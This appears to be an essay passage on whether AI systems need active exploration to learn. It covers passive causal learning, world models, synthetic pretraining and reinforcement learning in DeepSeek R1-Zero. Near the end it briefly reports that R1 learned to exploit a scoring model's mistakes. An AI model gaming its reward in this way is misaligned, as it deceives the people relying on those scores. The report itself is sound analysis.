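This doesn't show that base models can do the same, because every model in the follow-up had been through post-training. Not all of them did well either, and Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%. The successful models also relied heavily on active sampling during use, because each test run gave them new information. Lampinen and colleagues had studied, under much more controlled conditions, the same combination of a learner that may have been trained passively but can experiment once it is in use.

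### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Lampinen and colleagues argued that a learner could in principle acquire the skill of experimenting from records alone. They divided the skill into two parts. The first is a routine for experimenting, such as changing each variable in turn, which a learner can copy without understanding the system it is applied to. If the learner carries out the routine on a new system, the results will reveal that system's causal structure. The second part is using those results to reach a goal. The results contain all the information this requires, so a learner could in principle learn this part from records too.

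To test this, they built artificial systems with five variables, A to E. Some variables influenced others, so raising A might raise C, which might lower E. Every episode used a new system with different links and link strengths. The agent first had five steps in which it could set variables to any values it chose and see how the others responded. It then got a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and its reward depended on the value E reached.

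The agent, a neural network, learned only by imitating the recorded actions of a program that played optimally. The program changed each variable in turn, used the results to work out how the variables were linked, and chose the best intervention for the goal. Training adjusted the network to make the program's actions more probable, just as pretraining makes the next token in a document more probable. The agent's own choices had no effect on which records it saw.

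Lampinen and colleagues built the training records so that D never influenced E, directly or through other variables, though a shared cause could make them correlated. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. Suppose the agent sets D to 1 and E jumps, while changes to A, B and C barely move it. If the goal is to raise E, the agent should intervene on D, which no expert in its records had done for that purpose. The network couldn't treat the variables as interchangeable, because each had its own fixed input and its own action.

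The agents got close to the highest possible reward on these new systems. They could have earned some of it with simple strategies, so Lampinen and colleagues compared their choices with four such strategies. One repeats whichever action had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and another repeats the action that had changed it most, reversing the direction if necessary. The other two use only correlations between the variables. The agents' choices matched the optimal strategy much better than any of the four. The agents also coped with nonlinear test systems after training on linear ones.

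A second experiment tested whether agents could adapt which experiments they ran. Each episode now had ten variables, and a cue told the agent which five mattered. The expert changed only those five. Lampinen and colleagues kept some of the 252 possible sets of five out of the training records. When tested on these sets, the agents learned to change each relevant variable once and leave the others alone. They then used the results well, even though the links among the variables were also new.

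The third set of experiments was closer to ordinary perception. The agent saw a picture of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, it earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature mattered. It had three trials to find out. In each, it could change an object (turn a square into a circle, for example), pick one up and see whether a reward followed. In a final trial afterwards, it could no longer change anything and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different way. Agents trained on records of an expert succeeded with combinations of features they hadn't seen. They also succeeded when all three features started in an arrangement that made them harder to test, although at most two had started that way in any training episode.

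Explanations in the records helped the agent a great deal. During training it also had to predict sentences saying, for instance, that the correct feature was shape and that a particular object was the only square one. Agents that didn't have to predict the explanations learned the task less easily and generalised less well.

In another test, explanations supplied information that was missing from the rest of the data. The rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. When the unique colour, shape and texture later belonged to different objects, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. People who write about their experiments often say why something worked, so a text corpus contains many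 sentences that can supply this kind of information.

The Chinchilla test described earlier used a text version of this puzzle. Lampinen and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter base model four examples involving two features, and it could extend the method to a third, regardless of which feature they left out. It could do this only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable when they included both. On the two familiar features, it had some success without either. The researchers had selected the examples because they worked well on the familiar features.

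Lampinen and colleagues use these results to reply to Pearl, who holds that a system that only fits observed data can't answer questions about interventions. They accept the mathematics but deny that a passive learner's data must be purely observational. Data are interventional if somebody intervened to produce them, no matter who reads them later. If a technician forces warning light X on ten times and records in a maintenance log that Y came on nine of those times, a reader of the log can learn that X causes Y to come on without touching the machine. The web contains many such records, including scientific papers and accounts of how somebody fixed a bug.

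The reply refutes the claim that passive training confines a model to correlations. The experiments add to the reply because the agents went beyond the recorded answers and learned a method for finding new ones about systems nobody had described. Mitchell has to explain why a report of somebody else's intervention isn't enough, and these results make that harder.

The conditions favoured passive learning. The systems were small, had no feedback loops and allowed few possible experiments. The records came from a nearly perfect expert and were so numerous that the agent never saw the same episode twice. The five-variable expert worked out the causal links from experiments that appear in full in the records, so there was little hidden knowledge to cause the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. Human authors are less competent than these experts and reveal less of what they know.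 Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work on a related causal task in which plain imitation did poorly, and a more elaborate method did somewhat better only when it was forced to explore.

The agents also had to intervene during the test. In a follow-up experiment, observing a new system wasn't enough. The results show that a learner can acquire the ability to sample actively without having done so in training, which contradicts the learning claim where it seemed most secure. They don't show that a system can discover causes without anyone acting. Lampinen and colleagues still expect active training to produce more robust strategies, and say that passive learning is often less efficient.

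### Control learned from recordings

Controlling a body also seems to call for practice, and the passive kittens and Atari networks both failed at it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that did better. It learned to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. Getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

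Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid human players, and never interacted with the game during training. It first learned to predict how the screen would change after each action. Next it learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, starting from recorded situations. It chose actions, predicted the results, scored them with its own estimate of the reward, and adjusted its behaviour to score higher.

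Hafner and colleagues then ran it in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. A program built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model of language and images, learned from the same recordings by imitation alone and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its episodes.

The final stage of Dreamer 4's training doesn't quite fit the definition of passive learning, because the program's own choices affected the imagined play it trained on. But those choices only affected what it computed. All its information about Minecraft came from the recordings, so if it wrongly predicted that a wooden pickaxe can dig up diamonds, training on imagined play would only reinforce the mistake.

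This success counts against the conjecture by Ostrovski and colleagues that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed body of data. Several differences between Dreamer 4 and their passive networks may explain why it succeeded. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people doing many different things, while the passive networks learned from recordings of a single program that nearly always made the same choice. Dreamer 4 also learned to predict the results of actions, not just the reward to expect from them. Finally, its training penalised it for moving too far from the behaviour it had copied, which should have kept it away from actions that it overrated only because the data contained few examples of them.

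Dreamer 4 learned to predict the effects of players' actions even when most of its training video came without a record of those actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all 2,541 hours of video but included the matching mouse and keyboard actions for only some of it. With 100 hours of actions, predictions gained 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions gave over none on one measure of picture quality, and all of it on another. In another test, the model was given actions only for the game's ordinary landscapes and trained on two very different regions from video alone. Its predictions of what actions would do in those regions gained 76% of the improvement on the first measure and 80% on the second.

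Similarly, in robotics, Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned to predict video from more than a million hours of internet footage, then learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of recordings of human-controlled arms. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects with arms in two laboratories, without training on any data from those robots. It had to observe the results of its movements as it worked, so it was passive during training but active in use, like the agents of Lampinen and colleagues.

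*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer started with no human recordings, and every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps of playing the real game. The two programs learned under different conditions, so comparing them can't show how much an agent gains by choosing its own data. But a success rate of 0.7% leaves plenty of room for an agent to improve by playing the game itself.

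## Whether the corpus carries the exploration of its authors

Dreamer 4 never interacted with Minecraft during training, but the people in its recordings had played it for thousands of hours. Critics of the argument from language models similarly say that a language model could skip exploration only because the people who wrote its corpus had already done it.

### The objection, premise by premise

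The objection has four steps.

1. People find things out by active sampling. They look around, ask questions and run experiments.
2. They keep what works and write some of it down.
3. A model that trains on their writing inherits the results.
4. Its abilities are therefore evidence that intelligence requires active sampling, not evidence against it.

People explore, but they may not keep only what works. The web is full of untested horoscopes, rumours and diets, and a model reads those in pretraining too. But the corpus also contains plenty of tested knowledge, and passing knowledge on takes far less work than finding it. A combination lock that might take a million attempts to open takes only one if somebody has written down the combination. A corpus contains a huge number of such answers, so a model that has read them can do things it could never have worked out alone.

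Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues develop this view furthest in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but loses most of the detail. A language model does something similar with text, and also lets people rework it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

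Such technologies need something to pass on. Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals act on a changing world, build new models of it, and revise those models as evidence comes in. They write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They expect bigger models to still lack these abilities, but see no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not have them one day. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) restates the view and calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

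Much of this is compatible with the argument from language models, which does not include the claim that base models are agents. The comparison with a library is also incomplete, because a library can hold a book on how to run experiments but can't solve a new puzzle, as Chinchilla did when the hidden cause was a feature missing from its examples. Farrell and colleagues accept that models can reorganise what they have absorbed in novel ways. So the dispute is partly about whether reorganising inherited knowledge to solve a new problem counts as intelligence.

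### People inherit most of what they know

Most people who know that Antarctica is cold have never been there. They also take on trust the date of their birth, the shape of the solar system and the dangers of asbestos. If knowledge gained from other people's exploration doesn't count towards a model's intelligence, most human knowledge shouldn't count towards a person's. The best evidence for this reply comes from Farrell and colleagues themselves, who write that people have always depended on culture and that the ability to learn from other people's experience is arguably the secret of human evolutionary success.

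A critic can answer that people learn from both testimony and first-hand experience. A child who hears that the stove is hot can touch it, and has touched enough other things to know what "hot" means. Perhaps testimony makes sense only to a learner who can connect it to some first-hand experience. That is a reasonable idea about people, but it restates the learning claim, and capable base models are counterexamples because they learned a great deal from testimony without such experience.

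The objection therefore supports the origin claim but contradicts the learning claim, because if others can do all the exploring, an individual system can become capable without doing any. One could avoid this result by treating a whole civilisation as the learner and the model as part of its memory, since a civilisation certainly samples actively. But then the claim that intelligence requires active sampling would no longer place any requirement on a single machine.

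The objection does not establish even the origin claim. A hiker who finds the way with a surveyor's map depends on the surveyor having walked the land, but a map drawn from satellite photographs might have worked just as well. People explored before they wrote, but we can't conclude from this that a model needs data from explorers. Finding out requires training models on data that was not gathered by anyone trying to learn something.

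### Games and journeys without a purpose

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained networks on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The networks received only lists of squares, such as "C5, then D6", and learned to predict the next square. They were not given the rules or a description of the board.

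One network was trained on championship games between human players, and another on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. That program was not an active sampler in the sense used here, because nothing that happened in one game affected how it played the next. The network trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

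To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. The network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games with that opening. The researchers also trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict the colour of each square from the main network's internal activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games, 9.4% for the one trained on championship games, and about 25% for an untrained network. When they altered the internal activity so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, the main network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

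A passive learner inferred the state of a hidden board from randomly chosen moves. The comparison with championship games is less informative than it looks, because training included only about 112,000 of them, compared with nearly 180 times as many random games.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, report a comparison that is easier to interpret. They turned journeys through Manhattan into lists of compass directions and trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks learned from the shortest routes between two points, some from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and some from random walks. To imitate roadblocks, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one and checked whether the network could still reach its destination.

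| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training data | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Score for treating the same location alike (best is 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
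| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The score in the second row concerns two drivers who reach the same corner by different streets while heading to the same place. Both can take the same routes from there, so a network with a proper map should allow the same continuations for both.

Random walks gave much better results than efficient routes. The amount of data probably isn't the main reason. The routes with traffic supplied 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes and trained a larger network, but that network handled detours no better. A driver who always takes the best route never shows how to recover from a wrong turn. The passive Atari networks had a similar problem when trained on records of a player that nearly always made the same choice.

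These results count against the idea that purposeful data is always better, but not against exploration, because a championship player or an efficient driver has mostly finished exploring. The second step of the objection is also weaker than it seems, because people who keep only what works throw away the variety that a passive learner could have used.

The random walks still didn't produce a good map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets implied by that network's directions, they found impossible ones, including some that would need bridges over other streets. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random.

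*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit in Othello. The researchers trained networks further on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the state of the board, so a network should have treated two lists of moves alike whenever they led to the same board. On a measure of this where 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer, the type of network used in most language models, scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network that started from random weights. The pretrained networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. They had learned enough about the board to continue a game legally, but didn't apply all of that knowledge to other tasks.

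### Planets, weather and proteins

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained a network on 10 million simulated planetary systems, using 20 billion tokens of positions over time. It predicted orbits in systems it had never seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. This result is relevant because nobody designed the solar system, while a defender of the origin claim may object that people invented Othello and laid out Manhattan.

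The researchers then tested whether the network had learned the force that produces the orbits. In Newton's law, the force between a sun and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict forces, then used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. The formulas made no physical sense. One contained only the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of planetary systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

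*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the network's design rather than to learning by passive observation. The earlier team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions it saw during training, which taught it to cope with its own later mistakes without active sampling.

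The network now predicted orbits well, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. With 100 past positions to work from, it learned to fit an ellipse to them, much as Kepler had done. With only the last two positions, it learned a nearly exact representation of the force. The reason is that Newton's law needs no more than that:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt is the time between observations, and a is the acceleration due to the sun's pull. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where the pull at that distance is also 1. Its last two positions, 0.2 units of time apart, are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull reduces the first coordinate by 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the planet's correct next position to three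 decimal places. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something like this, because it can't reliably fit an ellipse to them.

The data contained no experiments in either case, so passivity can't be what kept the first network from learning about forces. But prediction alone didn't favour the deeper explanation, since the ellipse-fitting network predicted distant positions more accurately. The researchers also knew in advance that Newton's law needs only two positions, and they probed for the force because they knew it was there. If some of the planets had been knocked off course, whether or not the learner caused it, fitting an ellipse to the whole history would probably have worked less well.

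Real weather data gives a more practical test. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global atmospheric records and beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The atmosphere is not an author that explores, but the records came from reanalysis, which fills the gaps between observations with a physical simulation, so the training data already contained some human knowledge of physics.

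Protein sequences are harder to classify because no person wrote them, but evolution tried out enormous numbers of variants and kept the ones that worked. In 2023 researchers at Meta described ESM-2, a family of models that learned to fill in hidden parts of these sequences. The models' internal activity came to contain enough information about how proteins fold that a second network, trained on known structures, could use it to predict their shapes.

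By the definition used here, evolution counts as an active sampler if we treat a population as a learner. The population's current genes affect which variants appear next, and so what natural selection acts on, whereas a robot that moves at random has no such influence on what it samples. Evolution isn't an informed sampler, though, because mutations don't occur where a test would be most revealing. Because evolution can count as active sampling, protein models are poor evidence against the origin claim, and models of planets and weather are better.

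### Invented worlds and random programs

Some models do useful work after learning only from invented data. TabPFN fills in missing entries in tables, such as whether a patient recovered. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's developers trained it on millions of artificial tables. A program made each table by inventing a random set of causes and effects and calculating the entries from them. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that TabPFN performs remarkably well on tables in general, and that a decoder can extract information about cause and effect from its middle layers.

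Nobody had investigated the invented systems behind those tables. But the developers designed the generator with real tables in mind, so it may have carried their knowledge into the data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tried to exclude even that knowledge. Bloem fed random characters into a neural network with random weights, then fed some of the output through further random networks. A transformer was trained to predict the resulting text.

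A model would learn nothing from pure noise, because the best prediction is always the same. Passing the noise through a computation adds patterns that the model can learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Pure noise has none, although it is as unpredictable as data can be.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect such training to help with real data. Suppose a learner's predictions average over many programs, and one program that gets a weight of 1/1,024 describes the real source exactly. For any sequence x, the mixture then gives

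P_mixture(x) ≥ P_source(x) / 1,024

so its total loss is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits worse than that of somebody who knew the source all along, however long the sequence is. The catch is that a program for a realistic source may have a minute weight, and a real network only approximates the average. Bloem's transformer nonetheless predicted all six of the simple test datasets better than chance without training on them, and larger versions did better.

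In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let the source of invented data adapt to the learner. One untrained network, the generator, wrote short programs in a language much like Brainfuck, and a second, the learner, practised predicting their output. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the generator to write programs that would extend what the learner had recently learned. They had first considered rewarding difficulty, but a program can make its output hard to predict just by adding random bytes.

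The learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, music and speech, though it never trained on any of them. It could also learn some simple tasks from examples in its input. When adding two numbers, it first copied earlier numbers, then its predictions became uncertain. After about four examples it began to get the low-order binary digits of the sum right, and by eight the high-order ones too.

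Cowsik and colleagues compared this with a fixed source of random programs in the same language. The learner improved much more slowly on these and showed little sign of learning from examples. The adaptive generator had produced the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, but the researchers found it in none of 164 million random programs. This is good evidence that adapting the data to the learner can greatly reduce the training needed, which supports the efficiency claim. However, the two networks chose only what to compute, because the programs contained no information from outside. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with under 25 million weights each. The researchers didn't train the weights on natural data, but they used losses on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

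Their explanation of the results also clarifies what a model inherits from people. They split the usual formula for how loss falls with training into

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. D_u is the amount of data about universal patterns, such as repetition or nesting, and D_c is the amount about one particular world, such as who was king of France. A, B, C and the exponents are constants. Running more random programs can increase D_u but not D_c, because no amount of computing will reveal who was king of France. That information has to come from the world. This is a sound argument that knowledge requires contact with the world, but the contact can be passive, as it is for a weather station, which records conditions without choosing anything.

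Researchers have also trained models on artificial data before ordinary text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used grids of cells that change according to random local rules. They report that 164 million tokens of these patterns lowered perplexity on text by up to 6%. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, so a 6% reduction means the loss fell by about 0.06 nats per token. The patterns helped more than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with as little as 0.1–0.3% of algorithmically generated data let models reach the same loss with 55% of the original web text.

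*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the size of these gains. The researchers reproduced a 5.4% improvement from the cell patterns under the original conditions, but it disappeared when they started the weights that represent tokens at smaller random values. With equal total computation, invented data never lowered the loss on text more than ordinary text did, even when the models had to reread the same 100 million tokens. Invented data helped only when added to very small amounts of text, and that benefit was gone by a billion tokens. The models also lost what they had learned in the warm-up once they moved on to text.

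The origin claim is therefore false as a universal rule, unless designing a generator or choosing settings counts as active sampling. Models have learned the rules of a board game from random play, and learned to make useful predictions from synthetic tables. But no model trained on authorless data comes close to the range of a base model trained on text. The objection is right about where current models got their broad knowledge of the human world.

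### Whether explorers leave better data behind

The objection also implies that an active learner's data should teach a passive learner better than other data does. Bambach and colleagues tested this in 2018 with toddlers and their parents. Both wore head-mounted cameras and eye trackers while playing with the same toys in the same room. The researchers then trained some image-recognition networks on the toddlers' views and others on the parents' views. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys significantly better.

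Toddlers hold toys close to their faces and turn them over, so their views included many large, clear images of each toy as well as more unusual angles. The networks benefited from these views without choosing any of them. We can't tell from the data how much of the difference came from the toddlers' curiosity and how much from their short arms.

Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with what people were saying. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A passive learner can therefore learn what some words refer to from one child's experience. But the child had chosen where to look, and parents often name what a child is looking at. Without a comparison to video from a camera that nobody steered, the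 result doesn't show how much the child's choices helped.

Cowsik and colleagues come closer to a clean test. Their generator adapted its search for programs to one learner as it trained. They collected programs from different stages of that training into fixed corpora, then trained new networks that had no influence over the data. Networks trained on programs from later stages were better at predicting text, audio and images.

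This supports the third step of the objection. Exploration can put something valuable into a corpus, and a passive learner can get it out again. The Manhattan routes show that this depends on what the explorers leave behind, because a record of the shortest route contains only the end result of a search, while a toddler's views are highly varied.

### How choice enters a fixed corpus

Developers also affect what a corpus contains. They often decide what to include by training small models on different mixtures of text and seeing which does best. In DoReMi, a method Xie and colleagues published in 2023, a model with 280 million weights helped to set the proportions of web pages, books and other sources for one with 8 billion. The larger model needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy as one trained on the standard mixture. Lee and colleagues used trial runs to choose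 among their invented data. They found that simpler patterns prepared models better for computer code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text.

When developers use trial models to choose training data, the final model remains a passive learner, but the developers and trial models together form a system that samples actively from existing text. Similarly, a publisher might try out a textbook on one class and sell the revised edition to another. The first class's mistakes affect what the second class reads, but the second class still can't change the book. Trial models show that some of the efficiency of modern pretraining comes from choosing data well. They don't show that a model needs such help to become capable, since a poorer data mixture mostly means longer training.

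Newer corpora also contain text by earlier language models, many of which had been through reinforcement learning. A coding model may write a function, run it, get an error and fix it before somebody publishes the result. A later model trained on that function can learn something from the earlier model's trial and error, even though its developers did not intend to train it on another model's work. (Deliberate training on a stronger model's reasoning is a separate practice.) It is hard to estimate how much model-written text a corpus contains, because most of it is unlabeled.

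Training a model on its own uncorrected output would only confirm its mistakes, as Ortega and colleagues warned, but selecting among its outputs can add information. Suppose a model writes ten versions of a program and only three pass their tests. If people publish those three and delete the rest, the corpus gains information from the tests about which versions work, which the model lacked.

A base model from 2026 may therefore owe some of its ability to active sampling by other machines. This is another reason to test the argument from language models on older examples, such as GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

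### The slow loop through the web

Kulveit and Hadshar see the return of model-written text as the beginning of a larger change. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), they imagine people in Plato's cave, who know the world only from shadows on the wall, and a language model in a second cave, which knows the world only from overhearing those people. More and more of what the model overhears is about itself or was said by it earlier.

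Kulveit and Hadshar use active inference to treat a model's training as its perception and the effects of its output as its actions. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit describes training a base model as a strange edge case of active inference, in which the system receives input but does not act.

They call the loop open because models are trained only occasionally and on old data. They list several things that could close it, including continuous training on live data, internet access, and successive models similar enough to recognise their predecessors' text as their own. As the loop tightens, they expect models to learn more about themselves and make the world more like their predictions, though they call this speculative.

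Their example of such a pull is a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from it and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model works out the same explanation, it will predict those papers and blogs better, and training will strengthen whatever produced the explanation, even if neither model has this as a goal.

A simple calculation suggests when the pull would be strong. Suppose 1% of human authors use a certain phrase where it would fit, and a fraction m of each new corpus comes from the previous model. If the model reproduces the phrase exactly as often as its corpus did, the share stays at 1% and there is no pull. If post-training makes the model use the phrase twice as often as its corpus did, the share p settles where

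p = (1 − m) × 0.01 + m × 2p

With m at 20%, p rises to only 1.3%. At 40% it reaches 3%, and from 50% upwards it would keep growing until the model used the phrase every time. The effect is stronger if human authors start to copy the model, as Kulveit and Hadshar expect.

An accurate predictor therefore exerts little pull of this kind. Most of the pull comes from whatever makes a deployed model write differently from its corpus, such as post-training or the preferences of the people who prompt it and decide what to publish. Each pass through the loop also involves a new model. If that model starts from random weights, it has to rediscover its predecessor's explanation before training can strengthen it, so what one model learns about the effects of its own writing reaches the next only if it appears in the text.

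## What reinforcement learning added

Text that a chatbot writes may end up on the web and then in the next model's training data, but this feedback is slow, if it happens at all. Reinforcement learning makes the feedback fast and deliberate by training the model on its own scored attempts. Many of the abilities that now impress people most, such as solving competition mathematics and repairing large programs, became reliable only after developers began to train models this way. Critics of the argument from language models take this as support for the learning claim, since they think the models became fluent by reading but intelligent through practice.

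### How the loop works

DeepSeek used an unusually simple version of the loop to train a model called R1-Zero. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes each training step as follows.

1. The training program picked 32 questions with checkable answers.
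2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
3. A program scored each attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Attempts also earned credit for keeping to a required format.
4. The training program compared each score with the others for the same question, then made the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so.

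The comparison gives every attempt a number called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 attempts at that question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

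The method also limits how much one update can change the model, and penalizes the model for drifting from a stored copy of itself. Han and colleagues blamed a similar penalty for holding back their Go program. DeepSeek's penalty was weak, and the training program replaced the stored copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from where it began. It made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

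Reinforcement learning is active sampling as defined here, because each update uses the model's own attempts and their scores, and what the model has learned so far affects which attempts it makes. The attempts alone would provide no new information about the world, because the model wrote them, but the scores come from outside. Each score carries very little information. If the model solves a question one time in 100, checking an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average, and this average cannot exceed one bit at any success rate.

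People decide nearly everything else, including the questions, the answers or tests, and what earns a reward. The model can't ask for an easier question or look up a missing fact. Its exploration also isn't what Gopnik calls directed, because it writes whatever it assigns high probability, regardless of how much it might learn from the result. But R1-Zero still learns from mistakes that nobody else would have made in quite the same way, as an apprentice does when working through set exercises.

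### How much the models gained

DeepSeek's own tests show where the loop helped most. In the table, V3 is an ordinary chat model made from the same base, and R1 is the finished model, trained with several rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high school students. The base model's AIME score is R1-Zero's starting point.

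| Test (% correct) | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |

R1-Zero's score on academic knowledge barely changed, while its AIME score rose fivefold. Leaked questions can't explain the AIME gain, because R1 solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 competition, which took place after its training, compared with about 22% for V3.

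R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although its training did not reward length. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 711 and solved 24.7%. Writing more tokens adds computation rather than sampling, so part of what these models learned from active sampling was to work longer on a problem before answering.

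Other models' reasoning in the pretraining data may also have contributed to the gains. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's corpus contained answers by OpenAI models, and says that the corpus included many worked solutions. To test whether reinforcement learning depends on such text, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally post-trained version. The gain therefore doesn't require pretraining on the output of reasoning models.

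The method works best where a program can check answers easily and reliably. For general requests, DeepSeek used a second model to score the answers, and found that R1 could learn to exploit that model's mistakes if it trained on the scores for too long. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

The contribution of reinforcement learning is harder to separate from that of other training in models from 2026. The rise in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's MMLU-Pro score from 73.5% to 87.5% came from post-training as a whole. *No Second Run* describes 801-30B-A3B, a model trained without reinforcement learning. After imitating 6.33 billion tokens of examples, it was competitive on SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) and CyberGym (a security test) with other models, most of which had much more extensive post-training. The models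 also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much reinforcement learning adds.

*Thomson* (2026) compares training a model further with giving it more attempts. The released version of Qwen3.5-397B averaged 65.1 across four families of tests. Further post-training, which may not have been mainly reinforcement learning, raised this to 71.9. Combining four attempts by the released model raised it to 71.2 without further training. The extra attempts helped almost as much as the extra training, so perhaps the training mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes.

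### Ability or reliability

Researchers investigate this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt has a 0.92 probability of solving it at least once in k = 256 attempts.

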